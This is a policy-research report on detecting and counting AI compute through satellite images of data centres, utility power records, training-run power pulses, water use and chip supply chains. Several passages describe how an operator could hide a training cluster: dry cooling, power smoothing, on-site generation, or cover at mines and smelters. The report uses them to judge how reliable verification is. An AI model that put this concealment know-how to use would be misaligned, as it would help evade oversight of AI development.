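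It is harder to tell whether a building is running than whether it is finished. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that four of the eight Abilene buildings were operating. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational in Abilene, which corresponds to two buildings. The third and fourth had looked complete in a picture from March, although fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. Epoch AI now dates their opening to late May. The last and most expensive stage of construction is installing the chips, which happens indoors, where satellites can't see it.

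Forecasts can also be off by months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that Abilene would pass 1 gigawatt of facility power in July 2026. That takes seven buildings at 147 megawatts each, and the current estimate is that the last two opened around the start of November. A four-month error is small for a project that took more than two years, but a treaty inspector checking whether a cluster was ready to train would want a more accurate estimate.

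Even an accurate estimate describes capacity, not use. These data centres typically consume an average of 60% to 80% of the power they could draw, according to Epoch AI. The pictures also don't show who is using the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangement for any particular building is often secret. The Omaha entry lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. For part (b) of the traceability argument, the pictures are therefore much better evidence of an installation's location and size than of the work it does.

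### Checking what companies announce

Satellite images also help test official statements. The Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation that has long analysed images of nuclear sites, published two case studies. Their author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the studies apply the same approach more than they independently review it.

One case concerns a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 the developer, Khazna, announced that it had broken ground on a site with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. A Sentinel-2 satellite picture from the day before the announcement confirms this, showing the outline of the site and a line of disturbed earth. On 21 April 2025 Khazna declared the "steel structures" complete. A picture taken 18 days earlier shows that the builders had not finished the foundations, and what appears to be the steel frame was only nearing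 completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. The company had also promised that the data centre would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it was giving December 2026 for the first phase, which fits the pictures much better. All the pictures in the study were free.

The other case is xAI's first Colossus data centre, in Memphis. In July 2024 the local utility published an annotated picture that marked an existing 8-megawatt substation and the site of a future 150-megawatt one. Later pictures show a third substation about the same size as the second, so the study puts its capacity at 150 megawatts too. That estimate is supported by the utility's statement in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts and had asked for 150 more, for which a new substation was under construction. Epoch AI's estimates from the site's cooling equipment were much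 less precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published expected capacity of 300.

xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but by April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35, which the Federation of American Scientists calls a clear violation. The photographs led residents to complain, and xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines. In July the company got approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite picture from October shows 12. The April photographs came from an aeroplane that flew over the site to take them, which is easy to arrange in Tennessee. A government that wanted to protect a secret site could close its airspace to aircraft, but satellites need no permission to pass over it.

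The companies in these cases exaggerated their progress or built more than their permits allowed, but none was trying to hide the data centre itself. Stargate wasn't hiding its sites either. Epoch AI checked its seven announced American sites in April 2026 and found data centre construction under way or complete at six. At the seventh, in Lordstown, Ohio, some land had been cleared but no large data centre was going up, and the site turned out to be mainly a server factory. Checks like these would be valuable under an agreement in which each side declares its data centres, because inspectors would know where to look.

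In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite pictures are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is difficult to work out from them the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. The Federation of American Scientists replies that pictures can still verify visible equipment and construction progress, and can support broad estimates of capacity. This answers only part of the objection. Heim and Pilz were right about the chips, because the database gets their type from disclosures and sales figures. They now look too pessimistic about power, at least for large sites with visible cooling, where an estimate that is off by a factor of 1.4 can still distinguish a 200-megawatt cluster from a 20-megawatt one.

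### A test outside the United States

Most of the evidence so far comes from American sites, where researchers can use permits and investor calls to correct what they infer from satellite images. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a harder test of this approach because the company discloses less and US export controls give it reason to be discreet. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied Epoch AI's method there.

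The campus has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. One picture shows two buildings in the North zone with three cooling towers and a few small chillers between them. Buildings in the West and South zones have far more cooling equipment. Modern AI servers can produce more than ten times as much heat in the same space as average servers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone probably does not hold powerful AI chips. The cooling equipment helped identify the kind of computer as well as the size of the building, but it could not show whether the computers were used for training or inference.

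That left four finished buildings with dense cooling, whose IT power the model estimates at 286 megawatts. The researchers looked for small signs of which ones were running. One picture shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts" because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. These signs, and the cars parked outside, indicate that three of the four buildings were operating by August 2026.

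According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, builders began clearing land for the campus in October 2023, after an official ceremony, and the first building was running by June 2025. Others followed in May and August 2026. A local government notice recorded the formal completion of the fourth in September, and the researchers allowed three more months for installing servers. An observer would have had 20 months' warning before the first chips started running, compared with 16 months at Abilene.

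To convert megawatts into chips, Epoch AI also had to assume how full the buildings are and which chips they contain. Servers reportedly occupy about 76% of the racks in the surrounding development zone, so it scaled its estimates down by that proportion, from 286 megawatts to about 216. The three buildings in operation account for 170 of the 216 megawatts. From Huawei's sales and the opening dates, Epoch AI inferred about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Since a 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, the total comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents.

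The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000. At the lower end, Horinger would be a mid-sized cluster, and at the upper end it would nearly match the example training cluster. Power alone can be a misleading guide to computing capacity. Horinger has less than 40% of Abilene's capacity per megawatt because Huawei's chips are less efficient. An analyst who assumed Nvidia chips would have estimated more than twice the campus's real capacity.

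In a broad search of China's main data centre regions, Cottier and Bye found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. All three are far smaller than Colossus 2, which has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. The search is useful evidence about sites China builds openly, but a secret site would not have the opening ceremony and local government notices that Horinger had.

### How much the database covers

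Coverage has grown quickly since Epoch AI started in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) gives the figures for July 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives those for September.

| Date | Sites in the database | Estimated share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | 15% |
| July 2026 | more than 60 | 27% |
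| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 2026 | 96 | 46% |

The latest figure, from 3 December, has a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is so wide partly because the figure divides one estimate, the capacity of the sites in the database, by another, the number of AI chips in the world.

The missing half reflects Epoch AI's choices about coverage more than any concealment. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest data centres and, with some exceptions, leaves out those that opened before 2024. Many sites below 100 megawatts are missing because nobody has looked for them yet, and together they could hold a good deal of computing power. Because more than half of the world's AI compute may lie outside the database, a site's absence from it is very weak evidence that the site does not exist. A regulator with the power to demand records could do better, but an outsider has to find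 the remaining, smaller sites one at a time.

### Searching without a lead

Nearly every site in these studies was found through an announcement, a report or a filing. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that satellite images are suited to finding data centres without other leads, because the buildings can look too generic to recognise. It also regards automated detection as mainly an idea for the future.

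In 2025, Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built an image classifier to detect data centres in satellite pictures. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the classifier recognised every site above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts). One of the two smallest was a university cluster.

The result is encouraging for large sites, but the evidence is limited. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the total sample size or the number of sites above 10 megawatts, and a perfect score means little without the latter. Even 30 successes out of 30 would be compatible with a true miss rate of almost 10%. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range. Clymer could test the program only on data centres whose locations were already known. A search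 of a whole country would also depend on how often the classifier mistakes other buildings for data centres. If it did so once in every thousand buildings, someone would have to check a thousand false leads for every million buildings searched.

Data centres below 10 megawatts, which Koopmanschap and Barten equate with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, are likely to be harder to detect. Large cooling towers and water-cooled plants make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and buildings that small rarely have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside one stands out. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest.

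A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 0.1-megawatt installation fits entirely into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, which 43% of American commercial buildings also use. The 3-megawatt cluster that could train the trillion-parameter model is about the same size as the largest site that the classifier missed. The example frontier run draws more than 20 times the 10-megawatt figure. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this figure comes from a single public study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The section "Treaty proposals and the smallest cluster that can be found" compares the figure with other methods.

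Thermal cameras might help with sites whose equipment is out of view. The British company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that measures heat with 3.5-metre pixels, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Waste heat could reveal that a building has started operating, which ordinary pictures show only through clues like vapour and blurred fans. Heat can show that a building is full of busy computers, but not that they are working on AI. An image from SatVu's previous satellite, published by the space news site Payload, clearly shows the heat of a computing site in Rockdale, Texas, that was mining cryptocurrency.

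A builder who wanted to avoid notice could mostly use existing designs. Amazon already builds data centres without visible fans, Chinese utilities put substations under roofs, and many water-cooled chillers stand indoors. Each of these choices has an ordinary commercial or practical reason, and each removes a feature that analysts look for. The builder would still need somewhere to release the heat. An existing factory would provide good cover for a few megawatts, but hiding 200 megawatts would require a very large industrial site with a power supply to match.

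## What electricity and water use reveal

An H100 at full load draws about 700 watts. It calculates by switching billions of transistors, and the energy this uses becomes heat. An owner can save power by running the chips more slowly, but then needs more chips or more time. Including memory, processors and fans, *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) gives 10.2 kilowatts for a standard server with eight H100s. At that rate, 100,000 of these chips need about 130 megawatts, as much as 130,000 American households. Epoch AI's allowance for networking raises that to 145 megawatts. The cluster needs this electricity day and night for as long as the run lasts, and it usually comes from a utility that meters it.

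### The load a utility sees

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, someone searching utility records would look for a load that is high, continuous and nearly flat. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, but a training cluster keeps running because idle chips cost their owner almost as much as busy ones. Serving customers should make power use vary more over the day, but a company that fits training around the hours of peak customer demand, as Anthropic reportedly does, evens it out again.

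Many other customers also have flat loads, including cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and factories that run continuously, such as aluminium smelters, chip plants and paper mills. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a utility can see a 10-megawatt load but cannot tell from its size whether the customer is running AI.

How much this matters depends on how many such customers there are. The table combines Pilz and Heim's 70% confidence intervals for 2023 with Koopmanschap and Barten's comparisons.

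| Load | Rough size in H100-equivalents | Data centres worldwide | Other customers with similar loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 MW | 100,000 | 110–225 | Smelters, the largest cryptocurrency mines |
| Above 10 MW | 10,000 | 335–1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, chip plants, paper mills, large university campuses |
| Above 1 MW | 1,000 | About 1,325–30,000 | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores, large supermarkets |
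| Above 0.1 MW | 100 | 10,000–30,000 | Millions of mid-size businesses in the United States alone |

The count of sites above 10 megawatts was probably too low even in 2023, because it missed many Chinese and company-owned sites. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136; Average Size Increases* covers only large data centres belonging to the biggest cloud and internet companies, and reports that the number of these centres doubled in the five years to the end of 2024. The best new figure for smaller sites comes from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which expects 1,400 responses a year to a planned survey of American data centres of 1 megawatt or more, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). If each response covers one site, and the United States has about a third of the world's data centres, as Pilz and Heim estimated,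 there would be roughly 4,000 such sites worldwide.

Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match to a large training cluster in electricity use. The EIA has identified 137 in the United States with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or 75 megawatts each on average, and the largest reach 500. A mine would therefore be good cover for a frontier cluster. A smelter would be too, because its owner could shut down part of the production line and run chips on the electricity saved without changing the total on the meter.

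A flat load can be useful even if it doesn't identify an AI cluster. An authority with access to utility records could list every customer in its country that draws more than 10 megawatts around the clock, and send someone to inspect each one. It could not do this with a threshold of 0.1 megawatts. The 3-megawatt cluster that could train the trillion-parameter model falls between those two levels, as do hospitals and cold stores. A server running one copy of that model draws too little power for any such search to find.

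National electricity totals don't help find a single cluster. American data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). That is an average of 20 gigawatts, and the example cluster of 145,000 H100s would add less than 1.5%. The total is also an estimate. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, relied on input data from market-research firms.

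### The pulse of a training run

A large training cluster's load looks flat because utilities usually compare a customer's planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. Its power draw can swing sharply within an interval.

Chips that train a model together pause at the same moments to combine their proposed changes to the weights. Their power draw is near its maximum while they calculate and can fall almost to idle while they communicate. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's draw drops by 80% almost instantly, and proposes a power supply to absorb the change. If all the chips in the example cluster paused at once, the load would fall by about 80 megawatts.

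In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia published power measurements from a real training job on H100 GPUs. Most of the variation in power had a frequency between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second). They warn that the swings from large jobs can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts.

Total power use should be steadier during inference than during training. Chips that answer separate customers start and stop at different times, so most of their ups and downs cancel out. If 10,000 chips vary independently, their total power use varies only about as much as that of 100 chips rising and falling together, as all 10,000 do in training. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* charts power use across a cluster, showing a random pattern for traditional data-centre work and solid bands for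 training. These charts support the point only indirectly because they compare training with traditional work rather than inference.

The pulse can be visible well outside the site. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a research review, describes a year of records from Dominion, Virginia's main utility, whose instruments measure the state of the grid many times a second. The records showed a cycle of about 0.40 hertz, or one every two and a half seconds, which was at first mistaken for a stability problem. The review attributes cycles of this kind to synchronised AI training. A 15-minute average would have hidden the cycle, because it repeats about 360 times in that period.

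Faulty or badly matched equipment can also make a data centre's load oscillate. Dominion recorded an oscillation of about 14.7 hertz that lasted two hours, which the site's owner traced to the backup power units. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) lists others, at about 23 hertz in Texas and 11 hertz at a Meta data centre. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) reports that training can also produce fast fluctuations, between 5 and 30 hertz. Because the equipment oscillations fall within that range, the slower pulse is a better sign of training.

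A strong, regular pulse every few seconds is therefore good evidence of a large synchronised job, most likely training. Satellite images don't provide comparable evidence. But the absence of a pulse is only weak evidence against training. Much of reinforcement learning consists of generating attempts, which chips needn't do in step. Some training methods also let chips update the weights at different times. Choukse and colleagues note that these methods can make the model less accurate, but urge developers to explore them because they would reduce the swings in power use.

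### How operators smooth the swings

Operators have strong reasons unrelated to secrecy to remove the pulse. Long transmission lines tend to oscillate at less than 1 hertz, and the shafts of turbine generators at 7 hertz and above. A load that swings at one of these frequencies can build up vibrations and, at worst, break a shaft. In January 2019, a disturbance of about 200 megawatts from a faulty power plant in Florida set off grid oscillations that stopped only when the generating unit shut down. The synchronised part of a large training job's load could be bigger than that. Utilities may therefore limit how quickly and how far a customer's load can swing.

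Choukse and colleagues compared three remedies:

- **Software.** A program gives the chips pointless arithmetic to do whenever their real work pauses. The engineers' version could hold power at the chip's full rating and slowed training by less than 5%, but it wasted energy.
- **Controls in the chip.** Nvidia's GB200 can keep its own power above a set floor. In a simulation with the floor at 90% of the chip's rating, this used 10.5% more energy. Some variation remains, and a 100-megawatt job could not meet a 10-megawatt limit on swings this way.
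- **Batteries in the racks.** These charge during the pauses and discharge while the chips calculate, so they waste little energy. Slow swings need more storage than fast ones, which adds to the cost.

The engineers recommend combining batteries with one of the other two methods. Oracle prefers software for now. Its paper *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* says Nvidia's built-in feature lasts one to two years, depending on use. Choukse and colleagues had called the feature's expected life reasonable compared with the usual five years for a GPU, but noted that only real use would show how long it lasts.

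Power smoothing already works at scale. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that software completely removed the training pulses on a cluster spread over a region. With the *EasyRider* design, a rack's power can fall by 80% in an instant while its draw from the grid declines gradually over tens of seconds. Nvidia's newer GB300 racks can both store energy and deliberately burn power.

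A developer who wanted to hide a training run could use the same products without raising suspicion. Doing so would slow the run by a few per cent or use about a tenth more energy. Smoothing hides only the rhythm of the load, while the total stays as large as before, or grows slightly if the chips burn power to fill the gaps. Scher and Thiergart considered power measurements at sites that inspectors already know about, and judged that telling workloads apart this way would probably be difficult if a well-resourced state was trying to cheat.

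### Generating power on site

An owner can avoid the utility's meter by generating electricity on site. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a relatively straightforward way to defeat power monitoring at any scale. On-site generation is also becoming normal. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that about a third of the giant data centres proposed in 2025 planned at least some generation of their own. Natural gas and solar were the preferred off-grid sources. According to JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook*, markets including Ireland and Texas have introduced "bring your own power" mandates, and orders for turbines are rising sharply.

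A large cluster that generates its own power replaces one trace with several. The example cluster needs at least 250 megawatts, including cooling. Gas turbines that turn 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity would burn about 1.4 million cubic metres of gas a day to supply it. That much gas requires a pipeline or some 60 road tankers of liquefied gas a day. The turbines come from a small number of manufacturers, and air permits and aerial photographs can expose them, as happened with xAI's turbines in Memphis. The EIA also collects an annual report on existing and planned power plants, including their generators and cooling systems (EIA, 2025). Solar panels would need no fuel, but supplying 250 megawatts around the clock would take roughly 20 square kilometres of them, plus batteries.

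A small cluster gains much more from its own generators. The 3-megawatt cluster could run on about one tanker of gas a day, an ordinary delivery for a factory. In either case, a site that already had a power plant, such as a refinery or a paper mill, could hide both the fuel and the electricity among its usual purchases.

### Water

Water use is a weaker trace, because an owner can choose to use very little. Evaporative cooling towers, however, need a steady supply. Each litre that evaporates carries away about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so removing all 210 megawatts of the example cluster's heat this way would take 7.6 million litres a day, about as much as 25,000 Americans use at home. A local water company would notice a new customer of this size, but a power station or a food factory can use as much.

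Other cooling systems, such as the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site, release heat into the air and evaporate almost no water. Some systems evaporate water only in hot weather, and an owner with a well or river nearby may have no water bill. High water use can therefore support other evidence, but low use may only mean that the owner chose dry cooling, which usually increases the site's metered electricity use.

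### Who holds the records

Utilities have the most useful information, namely meter readings and, for large new customers, connection applications filed well before the chips arrive. Outsiders seldom see either. A foreign inspector would need the utility's cooperation, and in many countries the state controls the utility.

The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power, enough for about 340 H100s, to report their energy and water use every year. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt, and the EU publishes totals rather than figures for each site. The requirement took effect in 2024, about two years before the American government committed to anything similar, according to devtake's *The US government is about to make data centers show their power*.

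The United States has no such national duty yet. In March 2026 the EIA announced three voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies operating data centres (EIA, 2026). Several larger measures followed in the autumn.

| Measure | Who reports | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA data centre survey | Data centres | Energy use at sites of 1 MW or more | Proposal open for comment until 26 January 2027 |
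| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Utilities | Electricity sold to data centres, as a separate figure | Awaiting the president's signature |
| Large-load registry | Utilities | Customers of 50 MW or more | Approval granted by the federal energy regulator |
| Reliability standards for computing loads | Not yet settled | Sites of 50 MW or more on high-voltage connections | Proposal before the same regulator |

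The EIA plans to run its survey in 2027. TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* (2026) described the agency as moving toward a mandatory survey, but Voltgrid News notes that the formal notice does not specify whether companies must answer. A confidentiality law limits the EIA to publishing aggregate results and bars agencies from using companies' answers for enforcement. A regulator looking for a hidden cluster therefore could not consult those answers, and the cluster's owner would be unlikely to fill in the form.

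The other measures depend less on the owner's honesty. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) reports that Congress passed the act on 1 December. The act would make utilities report their sales to data centres separately, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). For a small utility with one large data centre, that total would be close to the electricity use of a single site. The registry is even closer to a list of possible frontier clusters. It applies in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒.

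A 50-megawatt registry would include the example cluster, even in its 60-megawatt version with newer chips. It would miss the 3-megawatt cluster, a fleet of servers running ten thousand agents, and any site that never connects to the grid. Partly because of gaps like these, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than rely on finding secret data centres.

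## Counting chips and following the money

Chips can be counted at the factory without finding the building where they end up, and the supply chain is concentrated enough that there are few factories to watch. The chips then pass through server makers, distributors and cloud companies, and each sale divides them among more buyers.

### From the lithography machine to the buyer

An AI chip combines several pieces of silicon in one package. The logic die does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it supply the data. Both rest on an interposer, a base layer whose dense wiring connects them. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks.

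TSMC first uses ASML's lithography machines to print logic dies on silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all the memory. TSMC then joins logic and memory in a packaging process called CoWoS. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to CoWoS of comparable scale. The finished chips go to server makers such as Supermicro, which deliver servers to cloud companies and other buyers.

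| Stage | Main companies | What an inspector could count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Machines | Gives factory capacity, not chips |
| Logic dies | TSMC | Wafers and working dies | The same factories also make other processors |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks sold to each chip designer | Buyers can stockpile them |
| Packaging | TSMC | Finished AI chips | Misses chips packaged elsewhere |
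| Server assembly | Supermicro and others | Servers and their first buyers | Buyers can resell |
| Installation | Cloud companies and others | Chips in racks | Requires knowing the site |

Packaging is probably the best place to count chips, because each chip first becomes a single object there and one company does most of the packaging. The total can then be checked against component counts. If each chip uses eight stacks of memory, a designer should be buying eight stacks for every chip it reports. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a public version of this exercise, which estimates how much of the world's logic, memory and packaging capacity the leading chip designers use. Packaging and memory limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. They are good things to count because a company has little reason to stockpile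 scarce parts unless it fears losing its supplier.

TSMC and Nvidia presumably know how many AI chips they have made and shipped. They do not publish complete figures, so outsiders have to estimate the numbers from revenue.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates sales from chip designers' reported revenue, estimated prices and occasional direct disclosures. Most of its 90% confidence intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central figure. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips, for which it has mainly indirect evidence.

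To estimate who owns Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's disclosure to investors that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts estimate that in 2024 Microsoft accounted for about 21% of all data-centre revenue, Meta for 11%, and Amazon and Google for 8% each.

The buyers' accounts can be used to check the estimates. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending even as AI drove that spending up. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised its estimate of the share to about 13%. Direct evidence is rare, and it can conflict with the estimates. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 GPUs that year from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The research firm Omdia later estimated that Meta had bought 224,000.

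Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's results to show how many chips this kind of tracing can account for. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to a named company. It attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

These figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents, not individual chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which is more than the entire Chinese total. An H20 has only about 15% of an H100's computing power, so those chips amount to 224,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk also gives Epoch AI's world total as 20 million H100-equivalents.

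The companies behind the 15.7 million are easy to identify. According to Epoch AI, five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and xAI account for the rest.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.3 million | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
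| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other or unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |

These totals are already far out of date. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all the AI compute in the table. Google's chips add to that. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. The world total should therefore pass 43 million by the end of the year. If a sixth of that still had no named owner, more than 7 million H100-equivalents would be unaccounted for.

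The share held by everyone other than the hyperscalers could rise or fall. The hyperscalers' share of the total rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, but Nvidia told investors that other customers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026.

### How large a hidden cluster could be

If the estimates for the world and for the named owners are right, all other owners together had 3.36 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so no unknown owner could have assembled a larger cluster than that. This is a loose limit, since it is 23 times the size of the example training cluster of 145,000 H100s.

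Most of the remainder has ordinary owners. Epoch AI thinks the majority may belong to "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, of which there are at least dozens. Tesla reported 120,000 H100-equivalents for training its own models. Nvidia attributes 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", a loose marketing term for projects that governments outside the United States promote, though neoclouds own many of them. Some of the remainder was smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025 (discussed in "What chip-smuggling cases show").

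However, the remainder is the difference between large and uncertain estimates. An error of 1% in the world total is 200,000 H100-equivalents, more than the example cluster, and the published intervals are much wider than 1%. The count can rule out a secret cluster with half the world's AI compute, but not one large enough for a frontier training run. It could not reveal the 2,100 chips, about 0.01% of the total, that could train the trillion-parameter model.

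The limit also doesn't apply to companies on the list. By Epoch AI's figures, each of the four largest hyperscalers owns four to seven times as much Nvidia compute as xAI. The example cluster would use only 4% to 7% of a hyperscaler's chips, so the company could run a secret project on hardware that everyone knows it has.

Official tracking from the factory could be much more precise than these estimates, because it would use the manufacturers' own records. It would also gain coverage quickly, because the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If an authority had recorded every new chip from the start of 2026, it would have covered more than half of the world's AI compute by the end of the year. Older chips would still be a problem, since they last for years and a small fraction of them could support a large training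 run.

### Why an owner is not an address

Researchers can identify the owners of much more AI compute than they can locate. At the end of 2025, they knew who owned 78% of it, while Epoch AI's satellite-based database of sites covered 15% in November 2025 and covers 46% now. A hyperscaler has data centres in many countries, and its accounts do not list the chips in each.

The company using the chips may not be the one that owns them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in it. ChinaTalk lists a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. If Oracle owns the chips and rents them to ByteDance, a table of owners would count them as American, even though they are in Malaysia and a Chinese company uses them.

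Such arrangements may be common. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies use about 1 million H100-equivalents in other countries, more than they get from any other source. The range is wide, from 600,000 to 1.8 million, because cloud companies seldom disclose their customers.

Customs records can also help locate chips by country. Using these records and data on domestic production, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. The Chinese figure is higher than the 6% in the ownership table, but the two estimates measure different things and cover different periods.

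Chips are hard to count at the border because they often cross it inside finished products, which customs officers record as servers, phones or cars. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) shows how many chips these records can miss. The United States reports only 3% of the world's chip imports and makes about 10% of the world's chips, which together account for about half of the chips it uses.

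### Chips from outside the usual supply chain

China is building a supply chain that inspectors at TSMC and the three big memory makers would not see. Huawei designs Ascend AI chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes logic dies for them, and another Chinese company, CXMT, makes memory. SMIC lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines that ASML sells to TSMC, so it uses an older form of lithography and fits only about half as many transistors into the same area.

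Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much slower, so its 2026 output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share would be 6%. But 880,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for six clusters the size of the example.

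Without production figures from Huawei, Epoch AI worked out the 2026 total from supplies of memory:

- 750,000 chips with a slower kind of memory, which CXMT could supply
- 430,000 older chips with Samsung memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled
- 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 chips with other smuggled memory

The sum agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. This is some evidence that chips can be counted from their components, but it is weaker than it seems because half of the sum comes from another press report about Huawei's plans.

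Foreign parts also make Chinese chip production easier to count, but Huawei is using fewer of them. Its leading chip of 2025 contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, so those suppliers' records could have helped show how many it made. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026. About 990,000 of the chips Huawei is making this year may contain only Chinese logic and memory. No foreign supplier could help count those chips, which at roughly half the speed of an H100 would be equivalent to about 500,000 H100s.

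For now, this supply chain is too small to undermine a worldwide count. Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei used only high-bandwidth memory made in China, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody could currently make frontier AI chips in a secret factory, because the plant would have to be too large and complex to hide. A foreign government would therefore probably know where the chips were made, even if it had to guess how many there were.

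ChinaTalk estimates that nine Chinese manufacturers besides Huawei (Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and six smaller companies) have sold chips equivalent to about 204,000 H100s. Epoch AI's count leaves these chips out because it covers only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The omitted chips are a small share of the world total, but together they exceed the example cluster.

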